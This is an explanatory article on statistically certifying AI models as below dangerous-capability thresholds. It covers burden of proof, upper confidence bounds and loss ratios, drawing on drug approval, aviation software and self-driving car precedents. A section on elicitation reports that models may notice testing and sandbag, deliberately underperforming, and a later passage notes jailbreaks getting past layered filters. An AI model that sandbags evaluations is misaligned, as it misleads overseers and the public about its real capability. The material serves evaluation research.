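# Certifying an AI Model as Below a Danger Threshold: Burden of Proof and Statistical Confidence

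## What it means to certify a model as below a danger threshold

An artificial intelligence (AI) model may have capabilities that someone could use to do great harm, such as guiding a beginner through making a pathogen or breaking into computer networks without human direction. Evaluators, who may work for the developer, a government body or an outside organisation, test for these capabilities before the developer trains the model further or releases it. If the results are low enough, someone may certify the model, which means concluding that its capability lies below a *danger threshold*, the level above which they would treat it as dangerous. Evaluators also call this "ruling out" the capability. If nobody can rule it out, the developer may have to add safeguards, delay the release or stop.

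Certifying a model in this sense requires choosing a numerical threshold and checking the model against it. Few authorities have chosen one. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) compared the European Union's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and the Council of Europe's AI convention, and concluded that none of them defines acceptable risk in quantitative terms. They argue that choosing the number is a value judgment for a public authority and should be kept separate from the technical task of checking the model. This separation is useful, but deciding how confident the check must be is also a value judgment, even though it looks technical.

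### Two errors

Suppose evaluators give a model a harmful task that it either completes or fails on each attempt, and they treat the model as dangerous if its true success rate is above 10%. The true rate is the share of successes over an endless run of attempts, so nobody can observe it. The certifier must reach a verdict from a few attempts.

| | True rate above 10% | True rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|
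| Model certified | False pass | Correct |
| Certification refused | Correct | False failure |

A *false pass* is the certification of a model that is above the danger threshold, and it mostly harms the public. A *false failure* is the refusal to certify a model that is below the threshold, which mostly harms the developer and its would-be customers.

Chance alone can produce both errors. Suppose the evaluators run 20 attempts. A model with a true success rate right at the 10% threshold has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of failing every attempt. A much weaker model, with a true rate of 2%, has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once.

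### Choosing the default assigns the burden of proof

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that stands unless the data are strong enough to reject it. The side that has to overturn this claim carries the *burden of proof* and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be for that side to win. At 95% confidence, evaluators may reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

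Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model is safe. The critic then has to prove danger, and 95% confidence limits the chance of failing a safe model to 5%. If the danger threshold is a 10% success rate and the test has 20 attempts, a model exactly at the threshold succeeds four or more times in 13% of tests and five or more times in 4.3%. The critic therefore needs at least five successes to block certification. The rule doesn't limit the chance of passing a dangerous model, and with so few attempts, false passes are common. A model with a true success rate of 20%, double the threshold, passes 63% of the time.

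If the null hypothesis is instead that the model is dangerous, the 5% cap applies to the chance of passing a dangerous model, and the developer has to prove safety. Twenty attempts are too few to do this. Even a model exactly at the danger threshold would have zero successes, the best possible result, 12% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed.

The same test result, say zero successes in 20, leads to certification under one default and refusal under the other. Any result from zero to four successes is too weak at this standard to prove that the model is above or below the threshold, so the choice of null hypothesis determines the verdict.

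The starting assumption also affects how thoroughly people test. If a model is presumed safe, anyone who wants a verdict of safety does best by running a short test. With a single attempt, even a success could not prove danger at 95% confidence, because a model at the threshold succeeds one time in ten. The same problem arose in a veterinary trial meant to show that short and long courses of medication work equally well in dogs. A *Letter regarding “Prospective randomized trial comparing relapse rates in dogs”* pointed out that someone who assumes equality and then fails to disprove it gains by collecting very little data, and called this a reversal of the burden of proof. *The use of statistical tools in field testing* notes that in field trials of genetically modified crops, starting from the assumption of a difference has the advantage of making those who claim safety responsible for running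 large, well-replicated experiments.

US wastewater regulators have tried both defaults on the same kind of data. Permit holders expose small organisms such as water fleas and minnows to their effluent and compare them with a control group. The older analysis by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) presumed the effluent non-toxic and limited the chance of wrongly declaring it toxic to 5%, but the agency never formally set a rate for the opposite error of passing toxic effluent. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) describes how effluent could pass an imprecise test because even a large harm to the organisms was not statistically significant, yet fail a very precise test because of a trivial difference.

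The newer test starts from the assumption that the effluent is toxic. The threshold for harm is set first. For long-term effects, an effluent is toxic if the exposed organisms do no better than 75% as well as the controls. The discharger must then show that its effluent does better than that. EPA (2024) explains in its training course that the effluent is declared toxic when the statistics cannot reject the null hypothesis. A discharger whose effluent is clean can improve its odds of passing by testing more replicates, so dischargers now have an incentive to collect good data. The agency offered the newer test as an option and left the older one in place.

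The burden of proof can be set separately from the standard of proof. EPA presumes toxicity, but depending on the organism, it accepts a false pass rate of 5% to 25% at the regulatory line. With a 25% tolerance, the 10% threshold above would need only 14 clean attempts. EPA also limited false failures, aiming to fail effluents with a true effect of 10% or less no more than 5% of the time. A proceedings paper, *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)*, objected that presuming toxicity raises the risk of false failures compared with the older methods. That is correct for small samples, and the developer of a harmless model faces the same problem.

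Other safety-critical industries mostly put the burden of proof on the developer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developers in aviation, medical devices and defence software must produce a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the product stays within the maximum risk the regulator allows. The remaining calculations follow that convention, so their null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous.

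### The upper bound, and what it costs to get under it

How many clean attempts does a developer need? A model with true rate *p* fails *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. As *p* grows, a clean record becomes less and less likely. The largest *p* that evaluators cannot yet reject is the one that makes a clean record exactly 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

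The *one-sided upper bound* is the highest true rate still compatible with the data at 95% confidence. Certification at 95% confidence requires this bound to lie below the danger threshold. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for the bound in small medical trials and uses it for planning. Up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin suffer permanent hearing loss. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the investigators can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate under the treatment is below 31%.

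With zero successes in 20 attempts, the formula gives 13.9%, above the 10% threshold. With zero in 28 it gives 10.1%, still too high, and with zero in 29 it gives 9.8%. So the smallest test that can certify this model is 29 attempts, none of which succeed.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for reasonably large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*. People who monitor drug safety call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. For smaller samples it slightly overestimates the bound. With 29 attempts it gives 10.3%, so a certifier who relied on it would refuse a model that the exact formula passes.

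A safe model can still fail a 29-attempt test, because even one successful attempt fails the model. A model with a true success rate of 2%, one fifth of the threshold, has at least one success in 29 attempts 44% of the time. The test's *power* is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Here the effect is a true rate well below the threshold, and for this model the power is only 56%.

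Evaluators can buy power with more attempts. If they run 46 and allow one success, a model at the line still passes less than 5% of the time, and the 2% model now fails only about 23% of the time. The same calculation works for larger plans:

| Test plan | Model at 10% passes | Model at 2% fails | Model at 5% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 attempts, no success allowed | 4.7% | 44% | 77% |
| 46 attempts, one success allowed | 4.8% | 23% | 68% |
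| 61 attempts, two successes allowed | 4.9% | 12% | 59% |

The last column shows that a model at half the threshold, which is safe by definition, fails all three plans more often than not. Evaluators would need about 180 attempts to give it an 80% chance of passing. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying software agents trained by trial and error, reports the same pattern for a 5% threshold at 90% confidence. About 45 runs suffice if none fail, but the required number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate nears the threshold. Tests with few attempts can therefore certify only models far below the threshold.

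Evaluators have to fix the plan before they see the results. Suppose a model passes if it has no successes in 29 attempts, but evaluators who see exactly one success extend the test to 46 attempts and allow that one. Each plan alone stays within the 5% limit, but under the combined procedure a model exactly at the danger threshold passes 7.2% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, propose a test that can stop early without raising the error rate and needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. They also applied their tests to published evaluations and report that several well-known claims of a missing capability rest on too few trials for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply.

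### How sure should the certifier be?

The 5% ceiling on false passes is a habit from scientific publishing, and nothing so far shows that it is the right one. A certifier who cares about consequences can instead start from how bad each kind of error would be.

Write *q* for the probability, given everything the certifier knows, that the model is above the danger threshold. Certifying it has an expected cost of *q* times the cost of a false pass. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) times the cost of a false failure. Certifying is the cheaper choice when

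*q* × (cost of a false pass) ≤ (1 − *q*) × (cost of a false failure)

Let *L* be the *loss ratio*, the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false failure. Dividing both sides by the cost of a false failure gives *qL* ≤ 1 − *q*, and so

*q* ≤ 1 / (1 + *L*)

If a false pass and a false failure are equally bad, the certifier should pass any model that is more likely safe than not. If a false pass is 10 times as bad, the model may have at most a 9% probability of danger. At 100 times, the limit is about 1%, and at 1,000 times, about 0.1%. Conversely, a certifier who accepts at most a 5% probability of danger is acting as though a false pass is 19 times as bad as a false failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same rule in terms of odds and gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary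 delay.

The derivation simplifies by treating every false pass as equally harmful, though a model slightly over the threshold is presumably less harmful than one far over it. It also allows only two actions, while in practice a certifier can order more tests or allow a restricted release. And nobody can measure the loss ratio for a catastrophe that has never happened. People who disagree about that ratio by a factor of ten will disagree by roughly a factor of ten about the acceptable probability of danger. Still, the rule makes the disagreement explicit by expressing it as a number that each side can be asked to defend.

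### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability of safety

The cost rule requires *q*, the probability that this particular model is dangerous. The 29 clean attempts don't supply it, because 95% confidence does not mean a 5% probability of danger.

A 95% confidence level describes a procedure. If evaluators apply the 29-attempt rule to many models that are all exactly at the danger threshold, about 5% of those models pass. We can't infer from this what share of passing models are dangerous, because that depends on how many dangerous models were tested. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95% applies to a long series of intervals, not to any single one. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls the mistake of applying it to a single interval the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy, and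 attributes it to confusing what a researcher knows before seeing the data with what they know afterwards. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports this mistake in every population studied, including people with long experience and substantial education.

To get a probability of danger, the certifier must combine the test with a *prior*, the probability assigned before the test. Suppose for simplicity that a dangerous model succeeds 10% of the time and a safe one 2%. A clean record in 29 attempts then has a probability of 4.7% if the model is dangerous and 55.7% if it is safe, so the record cuts the odds of danger by a factor of about 12. What that achieves depends on where the odds began:

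| Probability of danger before the test | After 29 clean attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 43% |

At a loss ratio of 100, where the limit is about 1%, the certifier should pass the model in the first row and refuse the other two, even though all three had identical test results. A model starting from even odds would need 55 clean attempts to get under the limit.

The shape of the prior matters too. Suppose the certifier uses a flat prior, which treats every true success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This also puts a 90% probability on danger, since nine tenths of the range lies above the threshold. Yet after 29 clean attempts the probability of danger falls to about 4%, compared with 43% in the table. It falls further because most of the dangerous models under the flat prior succeed very often, and a clean record rules them out much more strongly than it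 rules out a model just above the threshold. If developers tend to ask for certification when their models are close to the threshold, the flat prior makes the probability of danger far too low.

A certifier could base a prior on the previous model's results, the increase in training resources, or scores on related tests. All of these are open to argument, and a developer that chooses its own prior can choose a flattering one. This is a fair reason to keep fixed error rates. The 95% bound limits false passes at the threshold without requiring agreement on a prior, but it doesn't show whether the remaining risk is worth taking. The bound and a prior work best together, and Kaur asks evaluators who report a test without harmful results to also publish the loss ratio and the prior odds.

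### Errors that more attempts do not fix

The numbers above concern *sampling error*, the chance that a limited set of attempts misrepresents the rate at which the model succeeds under test conditions, which shrinks with more attempts. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and that evaluators report every test they run. If a developer may take the 29-attempt test three times and submit the most favorable result, a model whose true success rate is exactly at the threshold passes 13.5% of the time.

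A model's test score can understate its real capability, even when the success rate under test conditions is measured perfectly. The score depends on *elicitation*, the prompts, tools, budget and further training that evaluators use to bring out the model's abilities. If evaluators reach only half the success rate that a determined user would, then 29 clean attempts, which give an upper bound of 9.8%, are compatible with a rate of nearly 20% for that user. Evaluators can allow for this with a *safety margin*, a distance between the tested result and the threshold. Requiring a bound below 5% would cover a shortfall of one half, but it raises the number of clean attempts needed from 29 to 59. The margin is sufficient only if the real shortfall is no larger than the evaluators assumed.

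A *positive control* can help estimate that shortfall. Evaluators run the same test on a model known to have the capability and see how often the test brings it out. The estimate carries over only if the new model behaves like the control. Models may notice that they are being tested and deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Kaur points out that in that case the control makes the test look more discriminating than it is. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore wants any argument from incapability to include evidence against both sandbagging and ordinary under-elicitation, and holds that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the threshold. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and lists an inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities among the fundamental limits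 of evaluations. That seems right as a statement about certainty, but a bound that holds for a stated level of elicitation is still useful if it is always quoted with that condition.

A model's score on a capability test can overstate or understate the harm it could cause. A model may do well on a test of biological knowledge and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. One commenter on the LessWrong post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* disputed the argument that basic laboratory skills protect the public because they take months to learn from experienced scientists. The commenter had learned to use a pipette as a high-school intern and called the need for such skills a very thin line of defence.

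The threshold in the worked example counts single attempts, but a real attacker may make many. A model with a 2% success rate, which the certifier would like to pass, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts a clean record can cover when a task has several steps. In its example, evaluators divide a task into four milestones, start the model from a prepared state at each, and see it fail all ten attempts at every one. They want 97.5% confidence that the model has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, the record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts in use. If the model keeps each milestone it has passed, the record supports the claim for only 10. Both figures also assume that the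 model does no better at any step in real use than it did from the prepared states, which the test does not check.

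## How drugs, aircraft software and self-driving cars are certified

Regulators in older fields also have to accept or refuse products on limited evidence. How much statistical proof they require depends mostly on how rare the feared failure is. Drug regulators enforce a fixed error rate, because a few thousand patients are usually enough to show whether a drug works. Aviation regulators require failure rates too low to demonstrate by testing, so they inspect how engineers built the software. Self-driving cars fall in between, and their makers have gathered most of the evidence by putting the cars on the road.

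### Drug approval and the two-trial rule

Under a 1938 US law, a drug company filed evidence that its drug was safe, and the application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Congress reversed this default in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Since then, a company has had to show that its drug is effective as well as safe. It cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it, so a drug with inconclusive evidence stays off the market.

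The 1962 law calls for evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". According to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026), the FDA for decades took this to mean at least two studies, so that the second could confirm the first result was not a fluke.

In each trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing. The company must reject it with a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, which means an inert drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective by luck. If two independent trials must both succeed, the chance falls to 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600. Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard* describes this as a drop from 250 false positives in 10,000 to six.

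The figure of 1 in 1,600 holds only if the company runs exactly two trials. If it runs five on an inert drug and submits the best two, the chance that at least two succeed is about 1 in 170. The calculation also assumes that the trials share no flaw, such as a badly chosen outcome measure, that could make both succeed for the same wrong reason.

The two-trial rule also makes effective drugs more likely to fail. If each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, both succeed only 81% of the time. A single trial with as many patients as both combined could match the rule's error rate of 1 in 1,600 and would detect the effect about 91% of the time. The case for two trials therefore has to rest on replication, meaning that different doctors and patients produced the same result.

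### The change to one trial in 2026

In February 2026 the FDA lowered its default standard for approving a drug to one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, which may come from animal models, research on how the drug works, related drugs or patient records. Martin Makary, the agency's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who then ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced the change in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The article took the place of an official policy document, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. Former senior FDA officials quoted by Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

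The FDA had long been moving toward single-trial approval in practice. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains that Congress allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence in 1997, so the second trial was agency practice rather than a legal requirement. The Independent reports that roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs in the last five years won approval on a single study. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that one was the most common number of supporting studies from 2017 onwards. Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, expects the new default to matter mainly for common diseases, since cancer and rare-disease drugs already passed on one trial.

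The company still carries the burden of proof under the new policy, but the standard of proof has changed, and so has the default on whether one trial is enough. A company with one trial used to have to argue that it was enough, and now the FDA needs a reason to ask for another. Mondaq lists some reasons the FDA may use, including an unclear mechanism of action, a weakness in the trial, or reliance on a surrogate outcome, such as tumour shrinkage measured in place of survival.

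How much the second trial mattered depends on how likely the drug was to work in the first place. With trials that detect a working drug 90% of the time, the share of successful drugs that are in fact inert comes out as follows:

| Chance that the drug works, before any trial | Inert share after one successful trial | Inert share after two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |

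Dropping the second trial adds little risk for a drug with strong biological support, but among drugs that were unlikely to work, one successful trial in five is a false positive. Confirmatory evidence is supposed to distinguish these cases, and Makary and Prasad argue that modern biology does so well enough. They also say, correctly, that two badly designed trials can give false assurance. But the 2.5% error rate applies only to the trial, and nobody attaches an error rate to a judgment that a mechanism is plausible. Deva Puranam, a former head of quality investigations at the drug company Viatris, told European Pharmaceutical Review that the policy "creates space for outlier results to be mistaken for genuine breakthroughs".

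### Showing that a drug is not worse than a limit

Someone who certifies an AI model has to show that an effect, if there is one, is smaller than a limit, whereas a trial against a placebo has to show that an effect exists. The closest medical equivalent is the *non-inferiority trial*, in which investigators try to show that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a set amount. Companies run these trials when the new drug is cheaper or has milder side effects, or when giving patients a placebo would be unethical.

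A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug could be worse than an existing one by a set amount or more. Investigators fix this amount, the *non-inferiority margin*, before the trial. The null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least the margin. Investigators reject it if the upper confidence bound on how much worse the new drug could be is below the margin.

Suppose that 6% of patients on an established heart drug die within a month, and that earlier placebo trials show that it saves at least four lives per 100 patients. If the regulator requires a new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, the margin is two extra deaths per 100 patients. If the two drugs are equally good, the investigators need about 3,000 patients in each group for a 90% chance of passing. With a margin of one death per 100, they need about 12,000. Halving the margin quadruples the size of the trial,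 so companies have a strong interest in a wide margin.

Careless work can help a drug pass a non-inferiority trial, though it would hurt the company in a placebo trial. If many patients in both groups forget their pills, the groups' death rates move closer together and the new drug looks no worse than the old one. Regulators therefore want evidence that the trial could have detected a difference if one had existed, a property called assay sensitivity. Poor elicitation similarly makes a dangerous AI model look safer, and a positive control provides evidence that the evaluation could have detected the danger.

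The FDA has used the same method to set an upper limit on harm. In 2008, after reports linked a diabetes drug to heart attacks, the agency asked makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a large increase in cardiovascular risk. Before approval, the upper bound on the ratio of risk with the drug to risk without it had to be below 1.8. After approval, the company had to bring the bound below 1.3. If a drug adds no risk, a company needs data on about 122 heart attacks, strokes and similar events to have a 90% chance of meeting the looser limit, and about 611 to have the same chance of meeting the tighter one. The agency accepted more uncertainty at first so that patients would not have to wait for a trial five times as large. It moved away from the rule in 2020.

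### Using costs to set the error rate

The 2.5% error rate has no deep justification. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that trial designers took such values from other industries, especially manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a batch of goods does far less harm than wrongly rejecting a cancer drug. They later published, with Leah Isakov, a calculation of the error rate that would minimize total harm to patients.

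In the model, the drug either works or does nothing and has side effects, and the two are equally likely before the trial. Let *N* be the number of people with the disease and *n* the number of patients in each arm of the trial. A false approval causes a loss of *c*₁ for each of the *N* people, because they suffer side effects for no benefit. A false rejection causes a loss of *c*₂ for each of them, because they go without a drug that works.

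The trial has costs of its own. If the drug is useless, each of the *n* patients who take it bears *c*₁. If it works, every additional patient delays approval for everyone, and the model charges 0.004% of the full cost of a false rejection for each one. Write α for the chance of approving a useless drug and β for the chance of rejecting a good one. The expected cost is then

½ (*N c*₁ α + *n c*₁) + ½ (*N c*₂ β + 0.00004 *n N c*₂)

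A larger trial reduces α and β but raises the other terms. The best design is the combination of trial size and approval cutoff that minimizes the sum.

To put numbers on the costs, Montazerhodjat and Lo used US data on the burden of disease in 2010. They scored each disease by its deaths plus years lived with disability, divided by the number of people who had it or died of it. On this scale the side effects of medical treatment score 0.07, which they used as *c*₁ for every drug. The severity of the disease is *c*₂. The loss ratio in the table below is *c*₁ divided by *c*₂:

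| Disease | Severity | Loss ratio | Patients per arm | Best false approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 0.16 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 0.39 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 0.58 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

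*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts the optimal limit on the chance that an ineffective drug passes its trial at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By that estimate, the conventional limit of 2.5% is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lax for milder ones.

These results follow from the loss-ratio rule for certifying a model. With even starting odds, the regulator should approve when the trial result is at least *L* times as probable if the drug works as if it doesn't, where *L* is the loss ratio. For pancreatic cancer *L* is about 0.1, so the regulator should approve even when the result is up to ten times as probable if the drug doesn't work as if it does. A conventional trial with a 2.5% error rate and 90% power has a cutoff that corresponds to an *L* of about 3. In the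 study's model, that cutoff is right for a disease of severity 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25 diseases studied.

For prostate cancer, the model treats false approvals and false rejections as almost equally harmful, yet it sets a strict false-approval rate. The rate is low because the disease is common and less severe, so the delay from a large trial does less harm. The model can therefore use 2,414 patients per arm, which makes both errors rare. An error rate alone does not show how a regulator weighs the two errors, because it also depends on the size of the test.

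A severe disease loosens the standard for approval in two ways. Wrongly rejecting a drug does more harm, which lowers the cutoff. Each month of waiting also does more harm, which calls for a smaller trial, and a smaller trial makes both false approvals and false rejections more likely. In the pancreatic cancer trial, the delay from enrolling 1,027 patients per arm does about 4% as much harm as never approving the drug.

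The method depends on its cost estimates, and *c*₂ is probably too high. The model counts the full severity of the disease as the cost of rejecting a working drug, as if the drug would have cured the disease, but the trials are designed to detect an improvement of only one eighth of a standard deviation. A lower *c*₂ would make the optimal error rates for deadly diseases stricter. The model also adds up costs across people who may not agree about them. Montazerhodjat and Lo observe that a patient dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a company whose shareholders would pay for a lawsuit.

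A developer who says that delaying an AI model would withhold medical or economic benefits is making the same kind of argument. The formula can account for it, but the result depends on the loss ratio. A dying patient who takes a useless drug bears most of the harm and may have little to lose. If an AI model helps someone make a pathogen, the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk and got nothing from the model, so a loss ratio below 1 would be very hard to defend.

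### Aircraft software and the one-in-a-billion target

US aviation guidance sets a target of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours in a civil transport aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show why such a strict target is reasonable. A system that just meets it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over the 30-year lifetime of a 1,000-aircraft fleet, and it is only one of many systems on board.

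By the rule of three, engineers need three billion hours without a failure, about 340,000 years, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours. The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter limit, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The average time to failure is then ten billion hours. A test that runs until the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even this test would leave large chances of rejecting a good system (the producer's risk) and of accepting a bad one (the consumer's risk).

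A Bayesian calculation does not remove the need for long tests. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the software and then sees it run for some time without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for at least the same time again is 50%, so after 1,000 hours without failure there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds that the software will run for a million without failing essentially has to believe it is that reliable before the test starts.

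Engineers who fix faults as they find them get diminishing returns, because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini report that in one command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Data on some large systems showed that about a third of the faults each produced an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need a fresh failure-free period before they can trust the repaired program.

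Redundancy works for hardware, but how much it helps software depends on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft follows whichever output at least two of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the chance of failure per hour is about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli show that without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

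In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independent programs would. A likely reason is that some inputs are harder, so several teams' programs fail on them. For very reliable systems, testing can't show whether versions fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as independence would predict, yet engineers could test for 100 years and most likely see no joint failure. Developers who rely on several layers of AI safeguards face the same problem, since a jailbreak that gets past one filter may well get past the next.

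Certifiers responded by setting no numerical limit on software errors. Littlewood and Strigini quote the software standard that aviation authorities used at the time, whose drafters found no sufficiently reliable way to estimate how likely errors were to remain in finished software. The standard grades software by the damage its failure could do and requires more checks where the possible damage is worse. For software that could bring down an aircraft, engineers must trace each requirement through to code and tests, and show that the tests exercise every condition in every decision. A regulator who copied aviation certification for AI would get demanding process checks but no measured failure rate.

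Littlewood and Strigini sharply criticized the standard, which they read as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They preferred to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time assumed that safety-critical software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, however well engineers built it, and relied on separate safety mechanisms for any further protection. Butler and Finelli saw two choices, lowering the reliability requirement or giving up on measuring whether software meets it, and found neither very appealing.

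The strongest argument for the aviation approach is that good practice may produce very reliable software even though nobody can prove it beforehand. It is hard to know how much credit to give a good process. For an observer with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next project succeeds, after *n* successes in *n* projects, at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves a chance of failure far above one in a billion. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini judged that their basic message still held and complained that the industry had collected little hard evidence on whether the recommended practices work. Some people had cited their argument to defend the status quo, reasoning that certifiers can't be blamed for leaving out a proof that nobody can supply.

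### Self-driving cars and the 275 million miles

In the United States, no federal agency certifies driving software before a company uses it on public roads. Manufacturers declare that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, the federal regulator can order a recall afterwards, and states such as California issue permits. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires authorisation in advance, and its benchmark is a careful and competent human driver. Under either system, someone eventually has to show that the software is at least as safe as a person.

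Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how much driving this takes. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving fleet has no deaths in *m* miles, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its death rate at 3/*m*. Setting this equal to the human rate gives

*m* = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

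A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers could fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of none. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles.

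Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, has come closest to these numbers. By its own count, its cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2025 and 127 million by the end of September. At that pace, the fleet would reach 275 million around the end of 2026. Even with no deaths, 127 million miles would give an upper bound of 2.4 deaths per 100 million, more than twice the human rate. But Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes that other drivers caused. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count these too.

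Less severe crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so they support conclusions much sooner. In a 2025 comparison over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had on similar roads. By September 2025 the company put the reduction at 91%. This is good evidence that the cars injure fewer people. It supports a claim about deaths only if the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is roughly the same for the software as for people, which might not hold, since software may fail in unusual ways.

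The national death rate is also a disputable benchmark, because it includes deaths on rural highways and from drunk driving, while Waymo has mostly driven in a few cities with good weather. The company keeps updating its software, so a series of different programs drove those miles. Strictly, each update needs a new record. In practice people assume that an update makes the cars no worse. Littlewood and Strigini thought nobody should assume this about safety-critical software without evidence.

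### How far these methods transfer to AI models

Testing an AI model for a dangerous capability is easier in one respect than certifying an aircraft, because the evaluator can ask the model to attempt the harmful task repeatedly instead of waiting for a rare accident. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives ten inputs per second in service would need 1.14 million years of testing to meet the one-in-a-billion target. A program that receives one input a month would need 16 days if engineers could run each test in a tenth of a second. With a danger threshold as high as a 10% success rate, an evaluator needs only dozens or hundreds of attempts.

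Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the limit on such testing was now whether engineers could trust the simulator and the program that judged the results. The simulated environment and the grader are the same weak points in an AI evaluation.

These methods transfer less well to AI models where they rely on a stable population. A drug trial enrols patients who resemble the people who will take the drug, and a self-driving car meets much the same traffic next year as this year. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's failure rate applies only to a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to convert it into a rate for another. AI models have no fixed environment, because users invent new tasks after release and connect the model to new tools, and people with harmful aims look for inputs that the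 evaluators missed. A 2% success rate on the evaluators' tasks is therefore not an estimate of the success rate on tasks an attacker selects.

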